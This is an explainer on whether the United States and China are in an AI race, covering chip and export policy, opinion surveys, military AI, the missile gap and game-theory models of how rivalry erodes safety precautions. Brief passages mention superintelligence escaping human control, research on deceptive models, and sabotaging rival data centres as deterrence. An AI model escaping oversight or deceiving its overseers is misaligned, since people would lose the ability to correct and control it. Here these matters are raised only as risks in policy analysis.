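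China's AI Plus programme mainly addresses economic growth and an ageing population. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that it was very much in line with how the Communist Party had thought about AI six years earlier. China would probably have adopted a similar programme even without American talk of a race.

China's drive to make its own chips is more clearly a response to the United States, though mostly to American actions rather than words. The State Council was already worried about chips in 2017, but American export controls in 2022 gave Chinese companies a much more urgent reason to find domestic suppliers.

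Beijing limited imports of H200 chips even though Chinese developers badly needed computing power. According to AsiaOne, about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had withheld approval for large-scale imports. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

These restrictions also weaken one of the arguments for selling the chips. David Sacks had argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American hardware than for China to have a reason to build its own. But when the United States offered the hardware, Beijing rejected much of it. Sacks could reply that the Chinese had already learned from earlier controls not to depend on American suppliers. Liu and Widder's argument that race talk helps create its own evidence fits this history fairly well, since the controls encouraged the self-reliance that Americans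 then cited as a threat.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft covered technologies involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). A Chinese company would need permission to deploy a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website or an app. The commerce ministry exempted technology that was already public and promised simpler licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that, until the final list took effect, companies had to register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

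The draft looks like a copy of the American approach, and the rivalry probably influenced it. But the ministry also said it wanted to prevent misuse, and that most AI technology would remain freely exportable. The exemptions suggest Beijing did not want to give up the influence it had gained from open models. Like the American controls, the draft was meant to protect the country's technology without losing foreign users.

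### What happens when people read about a race?

*AI policy and U.S.-China relations* (2019) describes the best-known experiment, a 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford. Everyone first read that "an AI arms race is beginning" in which the United States and China were investing billions of dollars. Some people then read one of three short news articles, while a control group read none.

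The first article argued that the United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China and quoted a senior national security official. The second warned that an arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk. The third gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of all people. All participants then said whether they agreed that the United States should invest more in military AI, even if this made the arms race worse. They also said whether the country should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some advantages.

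The article about staying ahead of China had no detectable effect on support for military investment or cooperation. Only Musk's warning had a detectable effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent, according to the chapter. But Zhang and Dafoe wrote in their *Executive summary* that the warning "slightly decreases" support. A 27 percent fall isn't slight, so the figure may be 0.27 of a point on the scale used to measure agreement. The warning did not significantly change support for cooperation.

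This is weak evidence that race language has little effect on the public. Everyone in the experiment, including the control group, had read that an arms race was beginning, so Zhang and Dafoe could measure only the effect of an extra article. Their participants had also heard a lot about China before the survey, and one short article may not change a view that someone has held for years.

People who favoured military investment were about as likely to favour cooperation as anyone else (the correlation between the two answers was −0.05). Many Americans apparently did not see the two policies as alternatives, though people who read Musk's warning were more likely to see them that way.

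There seems to be no well-known experiment from 2025 or 2026 that compares a race framing with a neutral description. The closest recent work is *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed people in seven countries and included an experiment on trade-offs, in which respondents judged regulations with varying features. Support for regulating AI was highest in the United Kingdom and the two countries described as racing, China and the United States. The study did not test race language.

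American polls give different impressions depending on the question. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* concluded that the public broadly agreed with the White House about a race for dominance. But people can want their country to lead without being willing to give up much for it. In April 2026, Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* asked voters to choose, and a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead.

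A March poll reported in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) had a similar result. A coalition of actors, musicians and writers commissioned it, and they had an obvious interest in the answer. A forced choice between strict rules and staying ahead also leaves out people who think America could have both.

In June 2026, 54 percent of Republicans told Pew Research Center (2026) that it was important for the United States to lead in AI, compared with 34 percent of Democrats. Trump's race language therefore suits his voters, but the poll can't show whether it led them to care about leading or he chose it because they already did.

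## Are the two countries in a race, and is it an arms race?

The United States and China both want to lead the world in AI, and each watches the other closely, but they seem to have different goals. The leading American companies are trying to build superintelligence. The Chinese government mostly wants AI in factories, hospitals and offices, although some Chinese companies also want to build superintelligence. The competition isn't yet an arms race in the usual sense, because as far as outsiders can tell, AI is still a small part of both countries' defence budgets.

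A race requires competitors who know about each other and want the same thing, and there must be an advantage to coming first. Two people running through a park aren't racing if one is exercising and the other is late for a train. An arms race also requires each side to build up its military because the other is doing so.

Both governments are clearly aware of their rival. China's State Council surveyed other countries' AI strategies in its 2017 plan, and American officials often mention China. The Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI 'race'* (2026) includes a clip of the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". People disagree about what the goal is, what the winner would gain, and whether to call it an "arms" race.

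### Do both countries want superintelligence?

American AI companies openly compete with one another to reach AGI. In the podcast, the Brookings researcher Kyle Chan said this competition was driving their spending on data centres, which forecasters expected to reach at least a trillion dollars in 2027.

The American government's goal is less clear. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and the administration let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats those sales as a sign that Washington had not consistently behaved as if it were racing. David Edelman, a former Obama administration official who also appeared on the podcast, thought the race was mostly a way for American officials to justify policies they had already chosen.

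Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies AI risk, made the best-known case against the race framing in a 2025 paper, "The most dangerous fiction". Rendall and his co-authors quote its conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance was "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Ó hÉigeartaigh accepted that the two countries compete in AI but disputed the claim that both are trying to reach superintelligence first.

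That year, he and the researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers saw current AI methods as a promising step towards AGI but probably not enough to reach it. They added that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority and that there was no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project for it. In their view, the race to AGI was between American companies.

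Transformer added that the Chinese government had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state AGI project would need. Beijing's restrictions on H200 imports also suggest that it is not pursuing such a project. If it believed that the first country to reach AGI would dominate the world, it probably wouldn't leave hundreds of thousands of good chips in Hong Kong.

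These sources are not fully independent. The Transformer article is based on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh, whom Rendall and colleagues cite repeatedly. Chan reached a similar conclusion separately. He said in the podcast that China was "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled", meaning that its leaders were convinced AI would transform the economy but were not fixated on building a machine that could do everything.

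### What is China trying to do instead?

In April 2026, Chan told the House committee on China that the country was running several other races (*Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, 2026). Chinese companies were trying to make models cheaper to run, get more people to use them, and put AI into physical machines. The robot maker Unitree said it had built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. "Embodied AI", AI that controls a robot or vehicle, was a major priority in China's latest five-year plan and a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund.

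Giving models away helps with adoption. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. By March 2026 developers had made more than 100,000 new models from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). *Two Loops* suggested that data from robots and factories might eventually give China advantages that closed American models couldn't match. The commission had called for a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, but now described a way for China to lead that didn't depend on AGI.

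China may have chosen these goals partly because it couldn't afford the American one. Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years. Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, more than four times Alibaba's yearly average, and the four biggest American spenders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan attributed China's goals both to shortages of chips and money and to the government's own priorities. If the shortages matter more, China's aims could change once it can make enough good chips. Chan called that effort "Manhattan Project-like", and Beijing does treat chips with an urgency it doesn't give AGI.

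### The evidence that China is racing after all

The heads of the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all talked about pursuing AGI, which is also OpenAI's goal. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI only a starting point on the way to superintelligence. China has no government programme to build AGI, but American companies also began racing towards it without one, so its absence doesn't settle whether the two countries are in a race.

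Chinese officials also talk about artificial general intelligence. In April 2023, the Politburo called for attention to the development of general AI, and the five-year plan released in March 2026 says that China will "explore development paths" for it. Transformer read the plan's wording as cautious, coming from a government that hadn't committed to any approach. The Chinese term translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which is less dramatic than the English one. An official who uses it may be thinking of a technology with many uses, like electricity, more than a machine with exceptional intelligence.

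Some of China's best-known scientists want AGI but doubt that ever larger language models will produce it. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, argue that true AGI needs a body that can act in the world. If they are right, some of the money going into robots is also going towards AGI, and an American who counted only data centres would miss that spending.

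In November 2026 the party journal Qiushi discussed an intelligence explosion as a danger to human survival. Evidently some people close to the leadership now take the idea seriously, but their fear of superintelligence doesn't mean China is trying to build it first.

Even experts are inconsistent about calling it a race. In June, Chan answered "No" when asked whether "race" was the right word, because it flattened everything. After Kimi K3 came out in July, Chan said in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* that the bigger AI race was "the race between the U.S. and China" and called it a contest over global power. He may have changed his mind, or the word may just be hard to avoid at the start of an explainer. Edelman was less sure than Chan that the race was an American idea. He said it was "more baked into the dynamic in China", where he saw a political and economic imperative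 to win.

The United States and China both want to lead in AI, and in 2017 China's State Council set a target date for doing so. But it is probably false, at least for now, that both governments are racing to superintelligence.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

Edelman said that China was "Three months, six months, 18 months" behind the United States in AI, depending on whom one asks. In April 2026 Chan told Congress that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind.

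The research group Epoch AI has measured the gap between American and Chinese models using an index that combines many tests. It counts the months from when an American model first reached a given score to when a Chinese model matched it. In early 2026 it reported that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. If that average still holds, the best Chinese model in December 2026 is about as capable as the best American model was in May.

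The index covers only released models. It could also make Chinese models look closer to American ones than they are in everyday work, because a model trained on a stronger model's answers may do well on familiar kinds of test without becoming as good at unfamiliar tasks. Chan thought such copying was serious but did not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers had published real innovations that American researchers recognized.

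The United States would be much further ahead in a ranking by computing power, but China would come first in one based on downloads of open models.

### Is there a prize for coming first?

How much a seven-month lead matters depends on whether AI starts to speed up its own development. If AI improves at a steady pace, the country in second place gets the same abilities a little later, and the leader earns some extra money in the meantime. If AI does speed up its own development, a small lead could grow very quickly, which is why some people think the first country to reach superintelligence could dominate the rest.

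The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, found the race metaphor unsatisfactory because it implies a finish line and a winner with a decisive edge. Edelman thought that nobody would get "some big memo" announcing AGI, and that the advantage would go to whichever country spread AI through its economy. He compared this to 5G mobile networks. The United States built them too, but security officials still worried about relying on foreign equipment.

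In the most extreme version of the prize, AGI lets one country disarm the other. The political scientist James Fearon, in his chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), argues that this is very unlikely. To attack safely, a country would have to destroy nearly all the other's nuclear weapons at once, using a plan it had never tested in reality. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, or keep its systems off any network. Even a country with a far stronger economy and army therefore could not safely invade a nuclear power.

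Rendall and colleagues are less confident that anyone can know whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent. They say that speculating about it might be like gorillas pondering how humans could defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against certainty, but it can't show that superintelligence could defeat a deterrent. Fearon's argument is more specific and seems stronger for any AI that people can currently describe.

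### How China's military read AlphaGo

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, saw AlphaGo as a possible model for commanding a battle. Elsa Kania, the analyst who described the military's 2016 workshop on the games, said the PLA wanted "an AlphaGo for warfare". In *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study for a Washington think tank, she found that the PLA's early ideas about AI had come partly from watching American military projects, but that it was starting to develop its own.

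Kania's study *Battlefield Singularity* takes its title from an idea held by some PLA thinkers, who expected fighting to become too fast for human minds to follow. Beyond this point, Kania explained in Lawfare, keeping a person in charge of certain decisions could become a liability.

Go is a poor imitation of war, because both players see the whole board and neither can break the rules. Military researchers therefore turned to wargames, simulated battles in which players command the forces. Major General Hu Xiaofeng led this work at China's National Defense University. The Jamestown Foundation's *Learning Without Fighting* reports that Chinese strategists had learned from AlphaGo that a machine could invent better tactics than a person in a game comparable to a wargame. In September 2017, four months after Ke Jie's defeat, a Chinese program called Prophet 1.0 beat human wargaming teams seven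 to one.

Later programs were more sophisticated. The developers of AlphaWar, named after AlphaGo, said that experienced strategists had played with or against it for many rounds without realizing it was a machine. It still trailed the best humans at coordinating units and using weapons (Chen, in *Chinese AI plays war games like a human*). At the National Defense University's Joint Operations College, scientists built a "virtual commander" with the experience and personality of a human one. They kept it inside a laboratory because China forbids AI to lead its armed forces (Chen, in *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*).

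That rule suggests the generals had not accepted the more extreme ideas about machine command. Kania (2020) noted that the Central Military Commission had still not published any official strategy for AI. In January 2025, Hu and a colleague published an article in PLA Daily, the military's newspaper, on how AGI would change war. A translation and notes on its authors appear in *PLA Daily translation*. The article shows that at least one very senior military researcher is interested in AGI, which is more than most accounts of China's focus on practical and industrial uses of AI would suggest, but it doesn't show that the PLA is building AGI.

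### AlphaDogfight

In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. Heron Systems, a small company, won the contest, beating the much larger Lockheed Martin. Its program then beat an experienced Air Force pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset, 5–0.

The program had the big advantage of always knowing exactly where its opponent was, which no real pilot does. It also kept winning with head-on gun attacks, which pilots avoid in training because the aircraft might collide. But the research continued outside the simulator, and in 2023 an AI flew a modified F-16 in practice dogfights against a human pilot in another F-16.

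In June 2021 PLA Daily reported that a program had shot down one of China's top pilots in a simulator. The program may have been a response to the American AlphaDogfight contest, but the Chinese work could well have started before the contest's final, and training pilots against software is useful whether or not another country does it.

### Is it an arms race?

The best evidence for an arms race is a chain of reactions that began before AlphaGo. In 2014 the Pentagon announced a strategy, led by Robert Work, later the vice-chair of Eric Schmidt's commission, to use AI and autonomous machines, among other technologies, to make up for Chinese and Russian advances in missiles and other weapons. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government accused the United States of seeking "absolute military superiority" through new technology and said that intelligent warfare was approaching. In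 2023 the Pentagon launched Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous machines within two years. The deputy defence secretary, Kathleen Hicks, said it was meant to overcome China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people.

That pattern fits an arms race, but the United States was reacting largely to Chinese missiles and ships rather than Chinese AI. The war in Ukraine is another explanation for the recent interest in drones. Both countries have watched it closely, and both would probably be buying more drones even if the other weren't.

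The spending figures are hard to compare. Researchers at CSET estimated the Chinese figure below from purchasing contracts that the PLA published in 2020, so it leaves out any secret spending.

| Country and year | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2020 | About $5 billion | Military research related to AI, as estimated by Bloomberg Government |
| United States, 2021 | About $800 million | The Pentagon's own request for AI |
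| United States, 2024 | $1.8 billion | The Pentagon's own request for AI |
| United States, 2026 | $13.4 billion | The Pentagon's request for autonomous systems, including drones |
| China, 2020 | Over $1.6 billion | AI-related equipment and systems |

The first two rows are only a year apart but differ sixfold because they count different things. Much of the 2026 request pays for aircraft and boats, so comparing it with the 2024 request would give the misleading impression that American spending had risen sevenfold in two years. Even $13.4 billion was little more than 1 percent of the total defence request.

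China's official defence budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, to about 1.78 trillion yuan (about $245 billion). It also rose by 7.2 percent in each of the previous two years. Outside analysts think China spends considerably more than it reports, and the published budget has no figure for AI. Still, such steady growth looks more like a long-term plan to modernize the armed forces than a sudden response to an American AI programme.

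Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who writes about autonomous weapons, argued in a 2021 article that military competition in AI is dangerous but is not an arms race. In an arms race, he argued, rivals raise military spending unusually fast in response to each other. American military spending on AI in 2020, estimated at $5 billion, was about 0.7 percent of the country's defence budget. He also pointed out that AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity or the computer, and that armies adopt such technologies without racing each other to stockpile them.

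Heather Roff, an ethicist who studies military technology, had objected to the term "arms race" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. AI is a collection of techniques rather than a weapon, so a country can't have more machine learning than its rival in the way it can have more missiles, and a lead in AI research isn't a lead in arms. Roff also worried that the term would make governments treat ordinary scientific and commercial rivalry as a military threat.

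The German researchers Carlo Diehl and Daniel Lambach argued in 2022 that AI competition was real but was not a classic arms race (*(K)ein „AI Arms Race“*). With Stefka Schmid and Christian Reuter, they later proposed calling it a "geopolitical innovation race", in which governments see innovation as a way to gain prosperity, security and status all at once. They also found room for cooperation across borders, which governments rarely used, according to a summary by their research group, PEASEC (*Arms Race or Innovation Race*, 2025). In a shorter German version, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“*, Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) warned that the arms race metaphor distorts how AI develops.

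"Innovation race" describes most of what the two countries are doing better than "arms race" does. But it keeps the word "race", and a government that thinks innovation brings security can still see every foreign invention as a threat.

The usual reply to Scharre and Roff is that a general-purpose technology can feed a military rivalry without any visible build-up. The same data centre could run a chatbot and help to plan an air campaign. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in the same collection as Fearon, say that civilian and military AI are deeply integrated and often do exactly the same thing. Chatham House (2026) also found that the line between civil and military technology was blurring as investment grew in companies that serve both markets. Military power could then grow while military budgets stayed flat, and Scharre's 0.7 percent would not reflect most of that growth.

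This reply is right about the limits of budgets as evidence, but its argument can apply too broadly. If every data centre counts as a potential weapon, then any country with a healthy AI industry, including South Korea, is in an arms race with every other. Showing an arms race would require evidence that the armed forces were using civilian technology in response to their rival. Some evidence exists, such as the Chinese wargaming research and the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies, but it doesn't yet show the rapid mutual build-up that "arms race" normally means.

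### The missile gap

Countries can also arm themselves against a lead that doesn't exist. After Sputnik, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was about to have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. Some official forecasts predicted hundreds of Soviet missiles within a few years. The Air Force, which would operate many of the American missiles, tended to make the highest estimates. President Eisenhower doubted that there was a gap, partly because of spy-plane photographs that he had to keep secret. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the "missile gap" in 1960 and won.

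By September 1961, with the help of the first spy satellites, American intelligence had cut its estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The true number was probably four. The United States was well ahead but kept building, and by 1967 it had more than 1,000 land-based missiles. That year Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said that with better information about Soviet plans the country would not have needed such a large arsenal. By then the Soviet Union was building missiles quickly too.

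The false belief in a missile gap was only one cause of the American buildup. Kennedy's advisers learned early in 1961 that the gap didn't exist, yet he went on to ask Congress for more missiles. He had promised a stronger defence, and the Air Force wanted even more than he gave it. Belief in the gap had made the spending popular, and the programmes continued after that belief was abandoned.

Karl Mueller, a defence analyst, makes the general point in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs about a rival's AI can matter more than what the rival actually has. The risk of misjudging a rival is in one respect lower than it was in 1960, because anyone can download and test a leading Chinese model, while the United States had no Soviet missiles to test. But satellite photographs eventually allowed the United States to count the Soviet missiles, and they can't show how capable an unreleased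 model is.

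## Can talk of a race make AI more dangerous?

Talk of a race could make AI more dangerous by convincing companies and governments that they can't risk being careful. The theory is fairly persuasive, and the effect could be large, judging by a simple mathematical model. There is much less direct evidence, because talk of competition usually accompanies real competition and their effects are hard to separate. In one recent case that points the other way, Anthropic delayed training its next model in November 2026 to improve safety, although its rivals were only months behind.

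### The talk, the race and the victory

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished three dangers: describing AI as a race, which can do harm even if nobody is racing; an actual race, which can do harm whoever wins; and victory, which can be dangerous even if the winner was careful.

Talk of a race does harm by making precautions look like obstacles. Suppose a safety test would delay a model by a month. A company competing for customers would lose some sales, and its managers can weigh that loss against the value of the test. If they believe that second place means national ruin, almost no test seems worth the delay. An article in Lawfare made a similar point about regulation. It accepted that American superiority in AI brings some benefits, but argued that race framing turns these into "categorical imperatives", so officials skip the cost-benefit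 analysis they would apply to any other technology.

*The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines, warned that the race, "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality", makes technical precautions and cooperation between companies less likely. This is plausible, but the review did not measure this effect.

An actual race adds the danger that people neglect safety because a rival might finish first. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe 2022), a draft paper on risky technologies, gives a historical example. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller thought an atomic bomb might set fire to the nitrogen in the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. His calculations were flawed, but some worry remained until the first test in July 1945. The Americans continued the project despite this worry partly because they feared a German bomb. Germany surrendered two months before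 the test, but by then the project had other purposes.

A race can also make war more likely. Rendall and colleagues point out that two governments could each think they were ahead and expect to win a war, because a rival's AI is so hard to measure. A government that feared falling behind might also let machines make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union built a system, known as "dead hand", that partly automated a nuclear launch. Even a groundless fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis.

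Winning the race is dangerous because it could give one company or government more power than anyone could check. Even a democracy might abuse that power, or lose it to someone who would. Rendall and his co-authors add that superintelligence might escape human control, in which case both countries would have lost.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of how competition leads to carelessness. Several teams want to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed level of capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first. Precautions therefore slow a team down, and a less capable team can win by taking fewer.

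The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, or how much a team minds a rival succeeding. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − d. Its chance of a safe success would then be just under s − d, and so would its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, which is worth (1 − e)s to the follower. The follower therefore cuts its safety and overtakes when

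s − d > (1 − e)s

which simplifies to s > d/e. If the leader goes above d/e, the follower undercuts it, the leader responds by cutting its own safety, and so on until the leader is down to d/e. At that level the follower no longer gains by taking more risk. The leader can therefore afford safety of at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1, which is the formula in the paper.

With a lead of d = 0.2, the results are:

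| Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0% |

The technology and the lead are the same in all three rows. The rows differ only in how much the teams mind losing, and that changes the chance of disaster from 80 percent to zero.

Armstrong and his co-authors also found that information can be dangerous. Their formulas give the figures below for two teams whose capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1.

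| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at e = 1 | Chance of disaster at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance, where teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, is always the safest case. A team in that position knows that cutting safety will make its own AI riskier but probably won't change who wins. When teams know everyone's capability, the danger comes from close contests, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can work out exactly how much safety to give up. When teams know only their own capability, the weak ones take the risks. The table shows that full information can be safer than this partial information when enmity is low.

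Extra teams usually increase the danger. Under complete ignorance and with e = 1, going from two teams to five raises the chance of disaster from 50 to 80 percent. The risk falls if skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a team then gains very little by cutting corners.

### What could talk change?

Race talk could raise enmity (e), though it can't change how hard AI is to build. A government that takes "whoever wins AI wins" literally will see a rival's safe success as a disaster, which puts e close to 1. Someone who thinks both countries could prosper from AI would set e much lower.

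It isn't clear that talk of a race makes AI more dangerous. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, an article about staying ahead of China did not detectably change readers' views, though the executives and officials who choose safety levels might react differently.

Talk could also change how large people think the lead is. The model doesn't cover mistaken beliefs, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose e = 0.4 and the true lead is 0.2, but alarming speeches convince the leader that it is only 0.1. The leader will then choose safety of 0.25 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster will rise from 50 to 75 percent even though the true lead hasn't changed. The House committee on China made a claim about the size of the lead when it quoted an anonymous executive who put the American lead at three months rather than 18, a warning that was useful if the executive was right.

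A leader that made the opposite mistake and overestimated its lead as 0.4 would choose complete safety. The follower could then overtake it with a safety level just under 0.8, which would leave about a 20 percent chance of disaster. The leader would lose, but the world would be safer than if the leader had known its true lead.

In the model, teams that know nothing about their rivals assume those rivals are average. A real government without information often assumes the worst, as some American officials did during the missile gap, so the model does not show that governments should know less about each other.

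The model also leaves out a lot. Each team's capability is fixed, so teams can't invest more, steal a rival's work or sabotage it. They race only once, with no small accident along the way that might frighten everyone into being careful. Governments can't impose safety rules. Safety precautions always slow a team down, though in practice an AI system that reliably does what people want is a better product. Two exactly equal teams would take no precautions, even if the enmity between them were slight, which is hard to believe of real companies.

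In the model, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second-placed team, which may be another American company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November 2026 that leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Suppose an American rival is three months behind the leader and a Chinese one is nine months behind. By the d/e formula, the Chinese company would put more pressure on the leader only if its enmity were more than three times as great. American rivals may therefore do more to discourage caution than the Chinese competition that politicians talk about.

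### Later models

In 2020 The Anh Han and colleagues modelled an AI race over many rounds. When a team could win quickly, those that ignored safety tended to come first, which harmed everyone else. In a long race, they found, society would benefit from more risk-taking under some conditions, so strict rules for every kind of AI could do harm.

The model by Stafford and colleagues is closer to a contest between states. Two countries gradually learn more about a technology, and the one that is behind may catch up. In each period, a country can wait until it understands the technology better or deploy it now, in either a powerful version or a weaker, safer one. A more powerful version is more likely to win but more likely to cause a disaster that harms both countries.

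In Armstrong's model, a narrower lead is never safer. Stafford and his co-authors found that it can be, depending on how hostile the two rivals are and how far behind the follower is. If enmity is moderate, or the follower is hopelessly far behind, the follower doesn't gamble, and the risk rises when it catches up. If the two are bitter enemies and the follower is only somewhat behind, it gambles, and the risk falls when it catches up. The researchers compare this to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is a little behind can win only by cutting a corner, while one who is far behind gives up and one who is level has no need to cheat.

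This finding matters for export controls. Controls that keep a hostile China a few months behind could give it the most reason to gamble, while controls that keep it many years behind might not. The model can't show how far behind China is, but by most measures the gap is a matter of months, which ought to worry supporters of the controls.

Safety research can also backfire in the model. If researchers make a dangerous technology somewhat safer, a country that would have waited may decide to deploy it. Stafford and his co-authors found that this is more of a problem when enmity is low, because bitter enemies are already willing to take the risk. In their model, as in Armstrong's, greater enmity never reduced the danger, and this is the strongest theoretical reason to worry about hostile language.

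### The case for racing

Most people who want the United States to race know about these dangers but think losing would be worse. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this position carefully before arguing against it. The position relies on four assumptions: that AGI is possible soon, that whoever controls it first will be able to dominate everyone else, that it matters a great deal which country that is, and that some other country is racing or soon will be.

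Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher turned investor, put the case most forcefully in his 2024 essay, writing that in a race to AGI "the free world's very survival will be at stake". An authoritarian government with superintelligence might never face an election, a rebellion or a foreign army it couldn't defeat. Past dictatorships ended because dictators died, soldiers changed sides or other countries won wars. AI might remove all three possibilities, which would make the loss permanent.

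Aschenbrenner also argued that a bigger lead makes AI development safer, because a country that is two years ahead can stop for six months to fix a problem, while one that is only two months ahead can't. Armstrong's model supports this. At e = 1, doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 reduces the chance of disaster from 80 to 60 percent. The model can therefore be cited against racing, but it also gives the leader a reason to want a bigger lead.

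Another argument against slowing AI down is that it would also slow safety research, which needs advanced models. It is hard to learn how to control a very capable system by studying a weak one, and capable systems can do some of the research themselves. Amodei (2026) accepts part of this argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, when studying the available models for signs of deception would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". By September 2026, he thought models had become good enough to learn from, so extra time would now be valuable.

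In their 2025 strategy paper, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a different answer to the fear of losing the race. They proposed a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", which would let a country avoid defeat without having to win. If one country seemed close to dominating the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as bombing data centres. Since every country would know this, none would try to dominate.

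Deterrence is meant to prevent war, and it has the advantage of not depending on trust. But it requires each government to know how close the other is to dominance in AI, and either could easily get this wrong. One might, for example, mistake an ordinary data centre for a bid for dominance and attack it, which could start a war.

### The case against racing

The argument for racing treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by being selfish, though both would prefer that neither were. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with payoffs like these, applied here to the two countries:

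| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3 each | United States 0, China 4 |
| **United States races** | United States 4, China 0 | 2 each |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better either way. The same is true for China, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

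The 4 for racing alone is questionable, because a country that hurries towards AGI may lose control of it and gain nothing from being first. If that danger is large enough, racing alone is worse than mutual restraint, and the 3 and the 4 change places. Racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, but restraint is now the best reply to a rival that shows restraint. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma, because each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

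With these numbers, holding back is better if the rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. (The exact threshold is only an illustration, because only the order of the payoffs is meaningful.) Race talk can therefore also do harm by making the rival's restraint seem less likely. If the US government puts the chance of Chinese restraint at 80 percent, it should hold back. If speeches and headlines lower its estimate to 50 percent, it should race, even though nothing about its goals or about China has changed. China's government would then see the United States racing and have good reason to race too.

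Talk of a race can cause one if the countries face a trust dilemma, but not if they face a prisoner's dilemma, where both would race anyway. Which dilemma they face depends mainly on how likely a hurried developer is to lose control of its AI. Someone who thinks that risk is tiny should find the case for racing much stronger.

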